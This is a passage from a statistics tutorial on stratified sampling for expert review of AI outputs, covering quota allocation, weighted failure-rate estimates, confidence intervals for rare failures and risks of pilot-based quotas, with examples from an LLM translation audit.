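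Another argument for proportional quotas is that they give the strongest guarantee against large errors that holds whatever the failure rates are, as Choi and colleagues show. But this guarantee is too loose to be useful when failures are rare. With 1,000 reviews, it limits the error to 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is nine times the failure rate in the example.

### Adding reviews one at a time

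Neyman's formula rarely gives whole numbers. Rounding every quota up can add nearly one review per stratum, which matters when there are many strata, as in a Census Bureau survey Wright mentions that has 391. Rounding to keep the total fixed can also miss the best split. In one of Wright's examples, the formula divides ten reviews into 4.70, 3.66 and 1.64. The usual rounding method gives 5, 4 and 1, but 4, 4 and 2 has a lower variance.

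A different procedure avoids rounding altogether. The reviewers give each stratum one review, then add the rest one by one, always to the stratum with the highest priority:

*N*ₕ²*S*ₕ² / [*n*ₕ(*n*ₕ + 1)]

This is how much one more review in stratum *h* would reduce Σ *N*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ, since 1/*n*ₕ − 1/(*n*ₕ + 1) equals 1/[*n*ₕ(*n*ₕ + 1)]. Each stratum's gains shrink with every review, so taking the largest available gain each time is optimal here, though it can be a poor strategy for other problems. A team that stops early still has the best possible split for the number of reviews it has done. Morikawa and colleagues point out that the procedure is mathematically the same as the Huntington–Hill method, which the United States uses to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states.

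In the running example, the priorities after one review each are 80,000 for A, 793,800 for B and about 4 million for C. The next two reviews go to C and the one after that to B. A doesn't get its second review until C has ten and B has four. After 1,000 reviews, the quotas are 89 for A, 280 for B and 631 for C, and the priorities have fallen to about 20 in all three strata.

### Reviews that cost different amounts

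Reviews cost more in some strata than in others, since a medical answer may need a doctor while a trained moderator can judge an insult in seconds. If the budget is a fixed amount of money rather than a fixed number of reviews, and one review in stratum *h* costs *c*ₕ, the same derivation gives quotas proportional to *N*ₕ*S*ₕ/√*c*ₕ. A stratum whose reviews cost four times as much therefore gets half the quota it would otherwise have relative to the others.

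Suppose a review costs $1 in A and C but $4 in B, and the budget is $1,000. The best quotas for A, B and C are about 69, 109 and 494, a total of 672 reviews, with a standard error of 0.18 percentage points. If the reviewers kept the original Neyman proportions, they could afford only about 544 reviews, and the standard error would be 0.19 percentage points. The difference is modest, but it grows as the costs become more unequal.

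The one-at-a-time procedure also works when some reviews cost more than others. The reviewers divide each priority by *c*ₕ, so they always buy the largest reduction in variance per dollar. *Direct Proof of Exact Sample Allocation Optimality with Cost Constraints* (Wright, 2019) traces this version to Joseph Kadane, who developed it for audits in which some types of item cost more to check. The procedure guarantees the lowest variance for the amount spent when it stops, which may be less than the budget. In Wright's example, reviews cost $4, $1 and $9 and the budget is $55. The procedure stops at $47 because the next review costs $9. A different split that uses the full $55 reduces the variance by a further 15%. With hundreds of reviews, the leftover money would be too small to matter.

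### Failures that differ in severity

So far every failure has counted the same, but a wrong dose is worse than a wrong date. Reviewers can give each failure a severity score and estimate the average severity per output. The formula stays the same, except that *S*ₕ is now the standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose a failure in B counts ten times as much as one in A or C. Each output in B then scores 0 or 10, so B's *S*ₕ rises from 0.14 to 1.4. The Neyman quotas become 25 for A, 795 for B and 180 for C. These quotas reduce the standard error of the average severity by about a third compared with the original ones.

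They also raise the standard error of the estimated plain failure rate from 0.14 to 0.23 percentage points, slightly worse than simple random sampling, because C loses most of its reviews. A team that plans to publish both numbers should calculate both standard errors before setting quotas.

Severity scores that vary within a stratum can change the quotas even more. If one of the 90 failures in C had a severity of 100 and all the others had a severity of 1, *S*ₕ for C would be more than ten times as large. If every failure in A and B also had a severity of 1, C would get about 95% of the reviews. Even then, the experts would have only about a 1% chance of reading that one output, so 1,000 reviews can't measure harm from a handful of extreme cases, however they are allocated.

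### A failure rate for every category

Neyman allocation minimizes the error of a single overall estimate, but it can leave small strata with almost no reviews. Morikawa and colleagues warn that it may neglect groups that matter for fairness or safety. They recommend setting a minimum quota for each stratum, publishing the number of reviews in each, and deciding in advance which groups to report on.

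Suppose a team sorts its outputs into three harm categories, with 81,000 outputs in specialized advice, 16,000 in hate and 1,000 in weapons. If the failure rate is 2% in each, Neyman quotas are the same as proportional ones, and weapons gets ten reviews. The estimate of its failure rate would have a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, more than twice the rate itself.

In 1988 the statistician Michael Bankier proposed a compromise called *power allocation*. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* (Rebecq and Merly-Alpa, 2018) presents it with each quota proportional to *S*ₕ*X*ₕ^*q*/*p*ₕ, where *X*ₕ measures the size or importance of the stratum and *q* is a number between 0 and 1 that the team chooses. If *X*ₕ is the expected number of failures, then *q* = 1 gives Neyman allocation. Lower values of *q* shift reviews toward strata with few failures in total. When the failure rates are equal, as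 here, *q* = 0 gives equal quotas and *q* = 0.5 gives quotas proportional to the square root of each category's size.

| Allocation | Reviews in advice, hate, weapons | Standard error, overall | Advice | Hate | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman (*q* = 1) | 827, 163, 10 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Power (*q* = 0.5) | 643, 286, 71 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 1.6 |
| Equal (*q* = 0) | 334, 333, 333 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

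With *q* = 0.5, the standard error for weapons falls by nearly two-thirds and the overall standard error rises by less than a tenth. That is a good tradeoff for most teams that report by category, though Bankier gave no method for choosing *q*. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* describes a simpler compromise, a weighted average of equal and proportional quotas, which needs no estimate of the failure rates. Equal weights would give weapons 172 reviews and a standard error just under 1 point, with an overall standard error of 0.50.

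Rebecq and Merly-Alpa say power allocation with *q* near 0 gives every stratum the same relative precision (the standard error divided by the rate), but this is only roughly true when failure rates differ. In the running example, *q* = 0 gives relative standard errors of about 28% in A, 53% in B and 113% in C.

A team can also start from the precision it needs and calculate how many reviews that takes. *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* uses numerical optimization to find the smallest total sample that keeps the relative error of every stratum, and of the whole, below set limits. Reaching a relative standard error of 50% in each of the three harm categories takes about 550 reviews in total. If the failure rate in specialized advice were 0.1% instead of 2%, that category alone would need about 3,800. Teams should check such figures before promising a separate estimate for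 every category. In the running example, even using all 1,000 reviews on C would leave a standard error as large as its failure rate.

### Minimum quotas and full review

Minimum quotas are easy to combine with the one-at-a-time procedure. The reviewers first give each stratum its minimum, then add the remaining reviews by priority, skipping any stratum that has reached its maximum. Wright shows that the result is still the best split within those limits. *Optimal Multi-way Decision Trees for Stratified Sampling in Online Controlled Experiments* (2026) also sets limits for each stratum, typically a minimum of at least one and a maximum equal to the stratum's size.

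Setting a minimum number of reviews for a category can reduce precision only slightly. If the team in the running example insists on 200 reviews in A, the best quotas for B and C are 246 and 554. The standard error rises only from 0.142 to 0.148 percentage points, and the experts find about 45 failures on average instead of 24.

Sometimes the formula gives a quota larger than the stratum. Suppose a failure in A counts a hundred times as much as one elsewhere and the budget is 1,200 reviews. Neyman's formula then gives A 1,088 reviews, but A has only 1,000 outputs. The reviewers should read all of A and apply the formula again to divide the other 200 reviews between B and C, which get 61 and 139. With more strata, the second calculation may give another stratum a quota larger than its size. The reviewers then read that stratum in full too and repeat the calculation for the rest until every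 quota fits. *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation* (2021) proves that this procedure gives the lowest possible variance. A stratum that reviewers read in full adds no sampling error to the estimate.

This situation is rare when failure is a yes-or-no judgment. In the running example, the budget would have to exceed 11,000 reviews before the formula allocated enough to cover all of A. A team may still decide to read every output in a small, dangerous stratum so that it can act on each failure, but estimating the overall failure rate doesn't require it.

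### How exact the quotas need to be

A minimum of 200 in A reduces precision so little because the variance changes slowly near the Neyman quotas. The split of 200, 300 and 500 used earlier has a standard error of 0.149, only 5% above the lowest possible. Reviewers can therefore use rough estimates of *S*ₕ, provided the estimates aren't wildly wrong.

Rebecq and Merly-Alpa use this flatness to justify a mixed allocation. France's national statistics institute, INSEE, often sets the quotas in its business surveys halfway between the proportional and Neyman quotas. In the running example, the halfway quotas are about 49, 185 and 766. Their standard error is 0.150, which is close to the 0.142 under Neyman quotas and well below the 0.206 under proportional quotas.

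The halfway mix is useful because experts usually record more than one thing about each output. They might also note whether an answer was needlessly unhelpful, which may be unrelated to the risk strata. If that problem is equally common in all three strata, the variance of its estimated rate is 31% higher under Neyman quotas than under proportional ones, but only 10% higher under the mix. A team that reads each output for several purposes will usually do better with the mix than with quotas optimal for a single failure rate.

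## How do reviewed cases become an estimate for all outputs?

Suppose the experts in the running example follow the Neyman quotas. They read 89 flagged outputs (stratum A), 280 unflagged ones in a sensitive domain (B) and 631 of the rest (C), and find 18 failures in A, 6 in B and 1 in C. That makes 25 failures in 1,000 reviews, or 2.5%, more than five times the true failure rate of 0.47%. The raw share is too high because the experts read one in 11 outputs from A but only one in 143 from C.

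The *stratified estimate* fixes this by weighting each stratum's result by the stratum's share of all outputs. If the experts find *x*ₕ failures in stratum *h*, the estimate is

*p̂* = Σ *W*ₕ *x*ₕ/*n*ₕ

Here that is 0.01 × 18/89 + 0.09 × 6/280 + 0.90 × 1/631, or 0.54%.

In 1952 Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a more general formula, which works output by output:

*p̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ

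The sum runs over the reviewed outputs. *y*ᵢ is 1 if output *i* is a failure and 0 if it isn't, and *π*ᵢ is the output's chance of review, so dividing by *π*ᵢ is the same as multiplying by the sampling weight. In a stratified sample, every output in stratum *h* has an *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ chance of review. The stratum therefore contributes *x*ₕ*N*ₕ/*n*ₕ to the sum, and dividing by *N* gives *W*ₕ*x*ₕ/*n*ₕ, so the two formulas are the same for stratified samples, as Fogliato and colleagues show for model evaluation. The Horvitz–Thompson formula also covers systems like Pinterest's, where each output can have its own chance of selection.

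The variance formula behind Neyman allocation uses the true variation in each stratum, which nobody knows. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, give the standard version that uses only the sample:

*V̂* = Σ *W*ₕ² (1 − *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ) *s*ₕ²/*n*ₕ

For yes-or-no judgments, *s*ₕ² is the sampled failure rate times one minus that rate, multiplied by *n*ₕ/(*n*ₕ − 1). The finite-population correction, the factor in brackets in the formula for *V̂*, again makes little difference. The square root of *V̂* is the estimated standard error, 0.17 percentage points for this sample.

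### Why a poor classifier doesn't bias the estimate

An output in stratum C has a 631-in-90,000 chance of review, and if an expert reviews it, it counts as 90,000/631 outputs. Multiplying the two gives 1, so each failure in C adds one failure to the estimated total on average across all possible random samples. The same is true in A and B, so the estimate is unbiased.

The estimate is unbiased even if the flagged outputs are no riskier than the others. Liu, Zou and colleagues explain that automatic scores contribute through the sampling design, while the averages contain only human judgments. Suppose the classifier and the domain labels did not predict failure, so that 0.47% of outputs failed in every stratum. With the same quotas, the estimate would still average 0.47% over repeated samples, but its standard error would be 0.25 percentage points, compared with 0.14 for the original strata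 and 0.22 for simple random sampling. Using a bad classifier can therefore make the estimate less precise than ignoring it.

The guarantee depends on how the team carries out the review. If experts skip long or upsetting conversations, for example, the real chance of review is no longer *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ, and the weights are wrong. The team also has to fix the quotas before seeing any results, since quotas that depend on earlier findings need separate treatment.

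### An audit of 46,479 translations

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) used a stratified sample to estimate how often language models mistranslate Buddhist scripture from Pali, a classical Indian language. Three models each translated 15,493 passages. Metzger ranked all the translations by a preliminary risk score with three equally weighted parts: how unusual the Pali passage was, how much the translation differed from the other two models' translations, and how far the translation's numerical representation was from the original passage's.

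The 500 riskiest translations formed the first stratum. Metzger included all of them and drew a random sample of 500 from each of the other five strata. A panel of three language models evaluated every sampled translation, with a published English version for reference. A translation counted as having a major error if at least two of the models classified it as materially changing the meaning, leaving out something essential or making a similarly serious mistake.

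| Risk stratum | Translations | Reviewed | Major errors found | Major-error rate | Sampling weight | Estimated major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 500 | 500 | 140 | 28.0% | 1 | 140 |
| Rest of the top 20% | 8,796 | 500 | 23 | 4.6% | 17.6 | 405 |
| 20–40% | 9,296 | 500 | 17 | 3.4% | 18.6 | 316 |
| 40–60% | 9,296 | 500 | 7 | 1.4% | 18.6 | 130 |
| 60–80% | 9,296 | 500 | 11 | 2.2% | 18.6 | 205 |
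| Bottom 20% | 9,295 | 500 | 9 | 1.8% | 18.6 | 167 |
| Total | 46,479 | 3,000 | 207 | | | 1,363 |

The panel found major errors in 207 of the 3,000 translations, a raw rate of 6.9%. Weighting the sample gives an estimate of about 1,363 translations with major errors out of 46,479, or 2.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3% to 3.5%. The raw rate is more than twice as high because the top 500 made up a sixth of the sample but only about 1% of all the translations. They supplied 140 of the 207 translations with major errors in the sample, but only about a tenth of the estimated total. They add nothing to the sampling error, because the panel judged all of them.

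The sample also shows how well the risk score worked. The top fifth of the ranking contained an estimated 545 major errors, or 40% of the total. That is twice what a random fifth would contain, but a team that reviewed only the top fifth would miss about 800 major errors. Metzger could estimate the number missed only because the sample included low-ranked translations.

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes by the panel. To check the panel, Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labeled 500 of the translations. The panel labeled as major 85 of the 91 errors that Metzger considered major, along with 32 other translations. Metzger deliberately filled this check with difficult cases, so the panel probably disagreed with Metzger less often over the full set. Even so, 2.9% is better read as the rate of major errors in the panel's judgment than in an expert's.

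### Confidence intervals when failures are rare

Metzger's interval matches the *Wald interval*, the textbook method of taking the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This method assumes that estimates from repeated samples would follow a bell curve, which is reasonable with 207 major errors but not with a handful of failures.

Opoku and Banahene audited whether models do better on the published wording of benchmark questions than on rewritten versions, and in most cases the wording made no difference. To test how inaccurate the method can be, they invented a set of 1,000 questions where differences were rare and calculated the probability of every possible sample of 50. The nominal 95% interval contained the true value 91.3% of the time, and 94.7% of the time with 200 questions. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language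 Models*, likewise found that the Wald interval was among the least accurate methods for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1.

In about 53% of samples in the running example, the experts find no failures in C. Stratum C then adds nothing to the estimate or to the estimated standard error, even though most of the real sampling variation comes from it. The table shows the results if the experts find 18 failures in A, 6 in B, and either none or one in C.

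| Failures found in C | Raw share | Stratified estimate | Wald interval | Gamma interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 0.40% | 0.22% to 0.57% | 0.24% to 0.92% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.54% | 0.21% to 0.86% | 0.26% to 1.18% |

The Wald interval narrows when the experts find nothing in C, so the result looks more certain when they know less about the largest stratum. Over repeated samples with these quotas, the interval would contain the true rate only about 86% of the time. When it missed, it would nearly always be too low, which is the more dangerous error for a safety team.

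The gamma interval in the last column avoids most of this problem. Bayer, Fay and Graubard (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays*, adapted it from earlier work on weighted rates. Let *w*ₕ = *W*ₕ/*n*ₕ be the share of all outputs that one reviewed output represents. The method needs two sums over the strata:

*y* = Σ *w*ₕ*x*ₕ and *v* = Σ *w*ₕ²*x*ₕ

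Here *y* is the stratified estimate, and *v* approximates its variance when failures are rare. The lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that can't go below zero, with mean *y* and variance *v*. For the upper limit, the statistician adds the largest *w*ₕ to *y* and its square to *v*, as if the experts had found one more failure in the stratum with the largest weight, then takes the 97.5th percentile. If the experts found no failures in C, the upper limit is 0.92%, and the true rate falls well inside the interval.

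In simulations, Bayer and colleagues found that this interval contained the true value at least 95% of the time in every setting they tried. But when weights varied greatly, it was often two or three times as wide as the alternatives.

Other intervals make no assumption about how outcomes are distributed. Opoku and Banahene switch to one when an audit has fewer than 200 questions or when fewer than 30 show any difference. A similar rule for failures would require such an interval in the running example, where experts find about 24 failures. That interval would extend 4.9 percentage points on either side of the estimate, ten times the failure rate, so the gamma interval is a better choice for rare failures.

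### When a stratum has no failures

If the experts find no failures in a stratum, a team may also want to know how high its failure rate could be. If that rate is *p*, the chance of finding no failures in *n* random reviews is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so the *rule of three* sets the upper limit on *p* at 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

In stratum C the limit is 3/631, or 0.48%, which allows about 428 failures, more than the 380 in A and B together. Calling C clean because 631 reviews found no failures could therefore overlook the largest group of failures in the population. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that zero observed events don't imply zero risk. Doctors face the same problem when a small trial finds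 no side effects.

The rule of three gives only an upper limit. For a two-sided interval within a single stratum, Anglin recommends alternatives to the Wald interval, such as the *Wilson interval*, which moves the estimate slightly toward one half before calculating the margin. *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) notes that the Wilson interval resembles the rule of three when there are no failures. The Wilson upper limit for stratum C is 0.61%, or about 545 failures.

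Adding the upper limits for separate strata gives a total that is too high. Suppose the team had split C into ten equal strata, reviewed about 63 outputs in each, and found no failures. The rule of three would give an upper limit of about 428 failures per stratum, or 4,280 in total, even though the experts had read the same number of outputs as before. It is very unlikely that all ten samples would miss that many failures at once. Since the ten strata have the same sampling rate, the team can merge them before calculating the limit. The gamma interval doesn't require merging because it adds the largest weight only once.

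*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines how much a clean result, one with no failures, should change anyone's mind, which depends on the failure rates being compared. If the failure rate in C is 0.1%, a sample of 631 has a 53% chance of containing no failures. If the rate is half that, the chance is 73%, so a clean sample is only weak evidence for the lower rate. By Kaur's formula, it would take about 4,600 reviews without a failure to shift the odds tenfold toward 0.05%. Fewer reviews are needed when failures are more common, and 458 without a failure would shift the odds between 1% and 0.5% tenfold toward the lower rate.

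### Large weights and effective sample size

A single failure can dominate the estimate if its weight is large. If the team in the running example had given stratum C only 100 reviews, each failure found there would count as 900 failures, nearly twice the true total for all three strata.

Researchers can also estimate rare failures by sampling from a riskier distribution. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes generating outputs from an altered model that fails more often, then weighting each failure by the ratio of its probability under the target model to its probability under the altered model. The estimate has a large variance when a few failures carry most of the weight. It can also miss failures that the altered model rarely produces.

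One way to limit the weights is to mix in some ordinary random sampling, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does. In a stratified review, a minimum quota for each stratum has the same effect. If every stratum gets at least half its proportional quota, no weight can be more than twice the average. Quotas halfway between proportional and Neyman allocation always meet this condition.

The *effective sample size* expresses the cost of unequal weights as a number of equally weighted reviews. Leslie Kish, an American survey statistician, gave a simple formula that uses only the weights:

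(Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²

Here *w*ᵢ is the sampling weight of reviewed output *i*. For the 1,000 reviews under Neyman quotas, the formula gives an effective sample size of 761. Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, so this figure applies to a problem that is equally common in all three strata. For estimating the failure rate, the same sample is as precise as a simple random sample of about 2,300 reviews. A team that reports several results should calculate an effective sample size for each one.

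For the failure rate, the effective sample size is *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the variance of the estimate. With so few failures, the result can be badly wrong. If the experts find none in C, the estimated variance is too small, and the effective sample size is overstated at about 5,200. Some interval methods for weighted surveys use the effective sample size. Bayer and colleagues tested two of them on a condition that affected 0.5% of the population. When the cases were concentrated among people with the largest weights and the weights varied enormously, the 95% intervals contained the true value less than 60% of the time. The weights in the running example vary much less, but failures that a classifier consistently misses would be concentrated in the stratum with the largest weight.

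### Estimates for groups that cut across strata

Teams often want a failure rate for a group that isn't a stratum, such as Spanish-language outputs or a particular version of the model. They can estimate it by dividing the total sampling weight of the group's failures by the total sampling weight of all its reviewed outputs. If they know how many of the group's outputs are in each stratum, they should use those counts instead, because this removes some of the random variation.

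Comparing raw error shares between groups can mislead even when the groups come from the same sample. In the Pali audit, the panel found major errors in 31 of 987 sampled translations by DeepSeek's model (3.1%), 57 of 983 by Grok (5.8%) and 119 of 1,030 by Qwen (11.6%). These shares aren't the models' error rates, because an error in the top 500 counts once in the weighted estimate, while one from any other stratum counts about 18 times. If more of Qwen's errors came from the top 500, the weighted rates would be closer together.

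Small groups also have few reviews. Suppose Spanish outputs make up a tenth of each stratum in the running example and fail at the same rates as other outputs there. About 100 of the 1,000 reviews would be of Spanish outputs, with two or three failures among them on average. The standard error for the Spanish failure rate would be about 0.45 percentage points, almost as large as the rate itself. If the team knows in advance that it will need a figure for Spanish, it should put Spanish outputs in their own strata.

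Bayer and colleagues compare two methods of calculating intervals using a survey of 8,058 American adults who had never received a COVID-19 diagnosis. The survey estimated that 4.6% of such adults had antibodies to the virus in mid-2020, and the two methods gave similar intervals, 2.5% to 6.7% and 2.6% to 7.5%. For the 1,281 Hispanic participants, the estimate was 6.1%, and the intervals differed much more. The method based on effective sample size gave 2.4% to 11.8%, while the one based on the gamma distribution gave 2.4% to 20.0%. The weights varied so much that this group's effective sample size was only about 124 by Kish's formula. Bayer and colleagues think the narrower interval may be reasonable here, but a team with so few effective reviews should at least report that the upper limit depends heavily on the method.

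### Strata defined after sampling

A team may get a better classifier, or realize that it should have separated medical outputs, after drawing a simple random sample. It can still use the new information through *post-stratification*. The team sorts both the reviewed outputs and the whole population into the new strata, then applies the usual formula with the number of reviews that fell in each stratum. If 14 of 1,000 random reviews are of flagged outputs when 10 were expected, each of the 14 counts as about 71 outputs instead of 100.

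Post-stratification corrects for an unlucky draw, but it helps less than stratifying in advance. In the running example, it would reduce the variance by about 5% compared with simple random sampling, while proportional quotas reduce it by 9%. It also can't supply the extra reviews in A and B that make Neyman allocation so much better. The team should choose the new strata without looking at which outputs failed. Otherwise it could try several groupings and keep the one that gives the result it prefers.

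Post-stratification is riskier when the original sample wasn't random. The antibody survey relied on volunteers, and its researchers used a separate, random survey to work out how to weight them. Such weights can adjust for measured characteristics such as age or region, but they can't help if volunteers were more likely to have caught the virus than other people of the same age and region. Weights could likewise correct for the uneven response in the hospital pilot, but not for its reliance on volunteers.

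### Several outputs from one user

Outputs from the same user tend to resemble each other. Someone who asks about a rare drug all week may get the same mistake ten times, and reading all ten teaches the experts little more than reading one. If a team samples users and reviews *m* outputs from each, the variance is higher than for the same number of independent reviews by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

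When reviewers check several outputs from each user, the *design effect* is the factor by which the similarity of a user's outputs increases the variance of the estimate. The *intraclass correlation* *ρ* measures that similarity, from 0 if a user's outputs are no more alike than outputs from different users to 1 if they always pass or fail together. With 100 users, ten outputs each and a *ρ* of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8, so 1,000 reviews give an estimate about as precise as 357 reviews of independently sampled outputs would.

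The effect can be much larger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on questions about industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions generated from each underlying rule. A model that got one question right usually got the others from that rule right too, and the average *ρ* was about 0.9. The design effect was about 40, so the benchmark gave about as much information as 130 independent questions. For a model with 75% accuracy, the margin of error grew from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5.

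*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers on the Arena platform. Allowing for correlation between votes on the same prompt made almost no difference to the standard errors, because votes rarely shared a prompt.

Whether a safety team needs to correct for users who appear several times depends on how it drew the sample. If it picked individual outputs at random within each stratum, the ordinary variance formula is right for the failure rate in that pool, because the formula relies only on the random draw. But a team that uses October's outputs to predict November's also has to consider how the users might change. If one person caused 60 of the 90 failures in stratum C, the October estimate would still be unbiased, but it would poorly predict the failure rate in a month when that person stopped using the model.

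Reviewing one output per user avoids the design effect, but it changes the weights. A user with 500 outputs and a user with 5 are equally likely to have an output reviewed, so each of the first user's outputs is much less likely to be chosen. The sampling weight has to include the number of outputs the user had, so a few heavy users can strongly influence the estimate. A team that needs to read several outputs from each user for context can keep them all and adjust the interval instead. Anglin's simulations show that this requires both using the effective sample size and basing the margin of error on the number of people instead of texts.

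## What if nobody yet knows where the failures are?

Neyman allocation uses the standard deviation of outcomes in each stratum, which depends on the failure rates the review is meant to measure. Reviewers can guess the standard deviations from automatic scores, estimate them from a pilot, or revise the quotas after each review. Researchers test these methods against the *oracle*, the Neyman quotas calculated from the true standard deviations. Proportional quotas are an equally important comparison because they don't require guessing the standard deviations.

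### Quotas from automatic scores

Suppose a score is the probability that an output is a failure. If the average score in a stratum is *s*, the predicted standard deviation is √(*s*(1 − *s*)), which the reviewers can put into Neyman's formula without using any expert time.

In October 2026, Liu, Zou and colleagues tested such quotas on four collections in which people had already judged every item. They hid the human labels and revealed only the ones each method requested, so they could compare every estimate with the true average.

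| Collection | Items | What people judged | Labels per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 648 | Which of two answers is better | 162 |
| Chatbot Arena | 2,870 | Which of two answers is better | 717 |
| HelpSteer3 | 2,017 | Which of two answers is better | 504 |
| AttributedQA | 1,000 for each of 19 systems | Whether the cited evidence supports the answer | 250 per system |

Language models from Mistral and Qwen scored the three preference collections, and an automatic checker called AutoAIS scored AttributedQA. The team divided each collection, or each natural group within it, into ten score bins, then compared score-based quotas with proportional quotas using the same bins and number of labels.

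Score-based quotas reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems. The effects ranged from a 49.5% cut to a 71.7% rise. On the preference data, the effects were smaller, from a 7.1% cut to a 3.9% rise. There was also less to gain there, since even the best possible quotas would have cut the error on AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena by only 1% to 3%.

For the system with the 49.5% cut, human verdicts didn't vary within any of the five lowest-scoring bins. Labels there added almost no information, so allocating by score correctly moved them to other bins. For the system with the 71.7% rise, AutoAIS gave the 100 answers in the top bin scores of almost 1. The predicted standard deviation was therefore close to zero, and the bin's quota fell from 25 labels to 5. But the evidence did not support 23% of those answers, so the true standard deviation was 0.42, close to the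 maximum of 0.5. With 5 labels instead of 25, the bin added more than six times as much variance to the estimate.

A judge that is usually right can therefore still produce bad quotas if it is overconfident where human verdicts vary. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested the effect of confidence by making the judges' probabilities more or less extreme while keeping the bins fixed. More extreme probabilities (0.8 became 0.94) increased the error in 26 of 27 combinations of target and judge, while less extreme ones (0.8 became 0.67) reduced it in 20. Less extreme probabilities usually bring the quotas closer to proportional, which limits the damage from a wrong score.

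Score-based quotas lowered the error for most systems but didn't make it easier to pick the best one. With 250 labels per system, proportional quotas identified the best of the 19 systems in 99.1% of simulations, and score-based quotas did so in 97.2%. The best system happened to be one whose error rose under score-based quotas, by 51%. A team choosing between model versions should check how often its sampling plan would identify the right version, as well as the average error.

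Overconfident scores are more dangerous when failures are rare. In stratum C of the running example, the true failure rate is 0.1%. If the classifier's average score there were 0.001%, score-based quotas would give C about 146 reviews instead of 631. The standard error of the estimated overall failure rate would then be 0.24 percentage points, worse than the 0.22 from simple random sampling.

Liu, Liu and colleagues, who used a small model's repeated answers to predict where a larger model makes mistakes, guard against this by adding a constant to every predicted standard deviation. Their quotas are proportional to

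*N*ₕ(√(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)) + 0.75)

where *p*ₕ is the average share of the small model's ten answers that agree with its most common answer. On the test of academic knowledge described earlier, these quotas came close to the oracle, which would have reduced the error to 82.8% of random sampling's instead of 83.7%. Across four benchmarks, the method needed between 15% and 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision.

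The constant is large compared with the standard deviations, which can't exceed 0.5, so no stratum's sampling rate can be more than 1.67 times another's. That limit suits a test on which wrong answers are common, but it keeps the rates too similar when failures are rare. In the running example, even with the correct standard deviations, the same constant would assign 14, 101 and 885 reviews to strata A, B and C. The standard error would be 0.19 percentage points, compared with 0.14 under Neyman quotas.

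*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) shows that score-based Neyman allocation never selects for labelling a prompt that the judge scores with certainty. One remedy is to mix the design with uniform sampling, so that every prompt has some chance of selection. In one limiting case, however, an equal mix needs nearly twice as many draws as the best design.

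### Why a small pilot starves stratum C

A pilot relies on expert verdicts instead of the judge's opinion. Suppose the team in the running example uses 150 of its 1,000 reviews for a pilot, 50 in each stratum. On average, the experts would find ten failures in A and one in B. There is a 95% chance that they would find none in C.

The estimated standard deviation in C is then zero, and Neyman's formula gives C no further reviews. If the pilot finds exactly ten failures in A and one in B, the final quotas are 229 for A, 721 for B and 50 for C. The true standard error is 0.41 percentage points, nearly three times the Neyman figure and almost twice that of simple random sampling. But if the team finds no failures in C, it will calculate a standard error of about 0.05 points.

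A moderately larger pilot doesn't fix this. The experts would need to read 693 outputs from C, more than its Neyman quota, to have an even chance of finding a failure.

Economists have the same problem when they use a pilot to decide how many people to put in each arm of an experiment. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, notes that if all the pilot outcomes in one arm are identical, the usual formula assigns nobody to that arm in the main experiment. In simulations based on four field experiments, with pilots of 30 people, quotas taken directly from the pilot had an infinite average loss of precision in six of nine cases. In the stratified design the loss was 72%, while an allocation that ignored the pilot lost at most 5.6%.

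Pilots also mislead in less extreme cases. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, calculate when an estimated Neyman split between two groups does worse than an equal one. With bell-shaped outcomes, this happens whenever the ratio of the two standard deviations is between 0.70 and 1.43 for a pilot of 20, or between 0.81 and 1.23 for a pilot of 50. The pilot has to be larger when outcomes have heavy tails, where a few extreme values account for most of the variance, as with a failure that occurs once in 1,000 outputs.

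### Minimum quotas and prior rates

The simplest protection is a minimum quota. Suppose every stratum must get at least half its proportional share, which is 450 reviews for C. If the pilot finds no failures in C, 133 of the other 550 reviews go to A and 417 to B. The standard error is then 0.15 percentage points, compared with 0.14 under the oracle's quotas.

A team can also set quotas using a prior rate, such as last month's failure rate in each stratum. The prior doesn't have to be accurate, because for rare failures the quota depends on roughly the square root of the rate. If the team knows the rates in A and B but its prior for C is four times too high or too low, the standard error is still about 0.15 points.

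A team with no history can add an imaginary half-failure and half-pass to each stratum's pilot results before calculating the standard deviations. Fifty clean reviews in C then give an estimated failure rate of about 1% instead of zero. This estimate is ten times too high, so C gets too many reviews (811), but that does far less harm than giving it too few, and the standard error is only 0.16 points.

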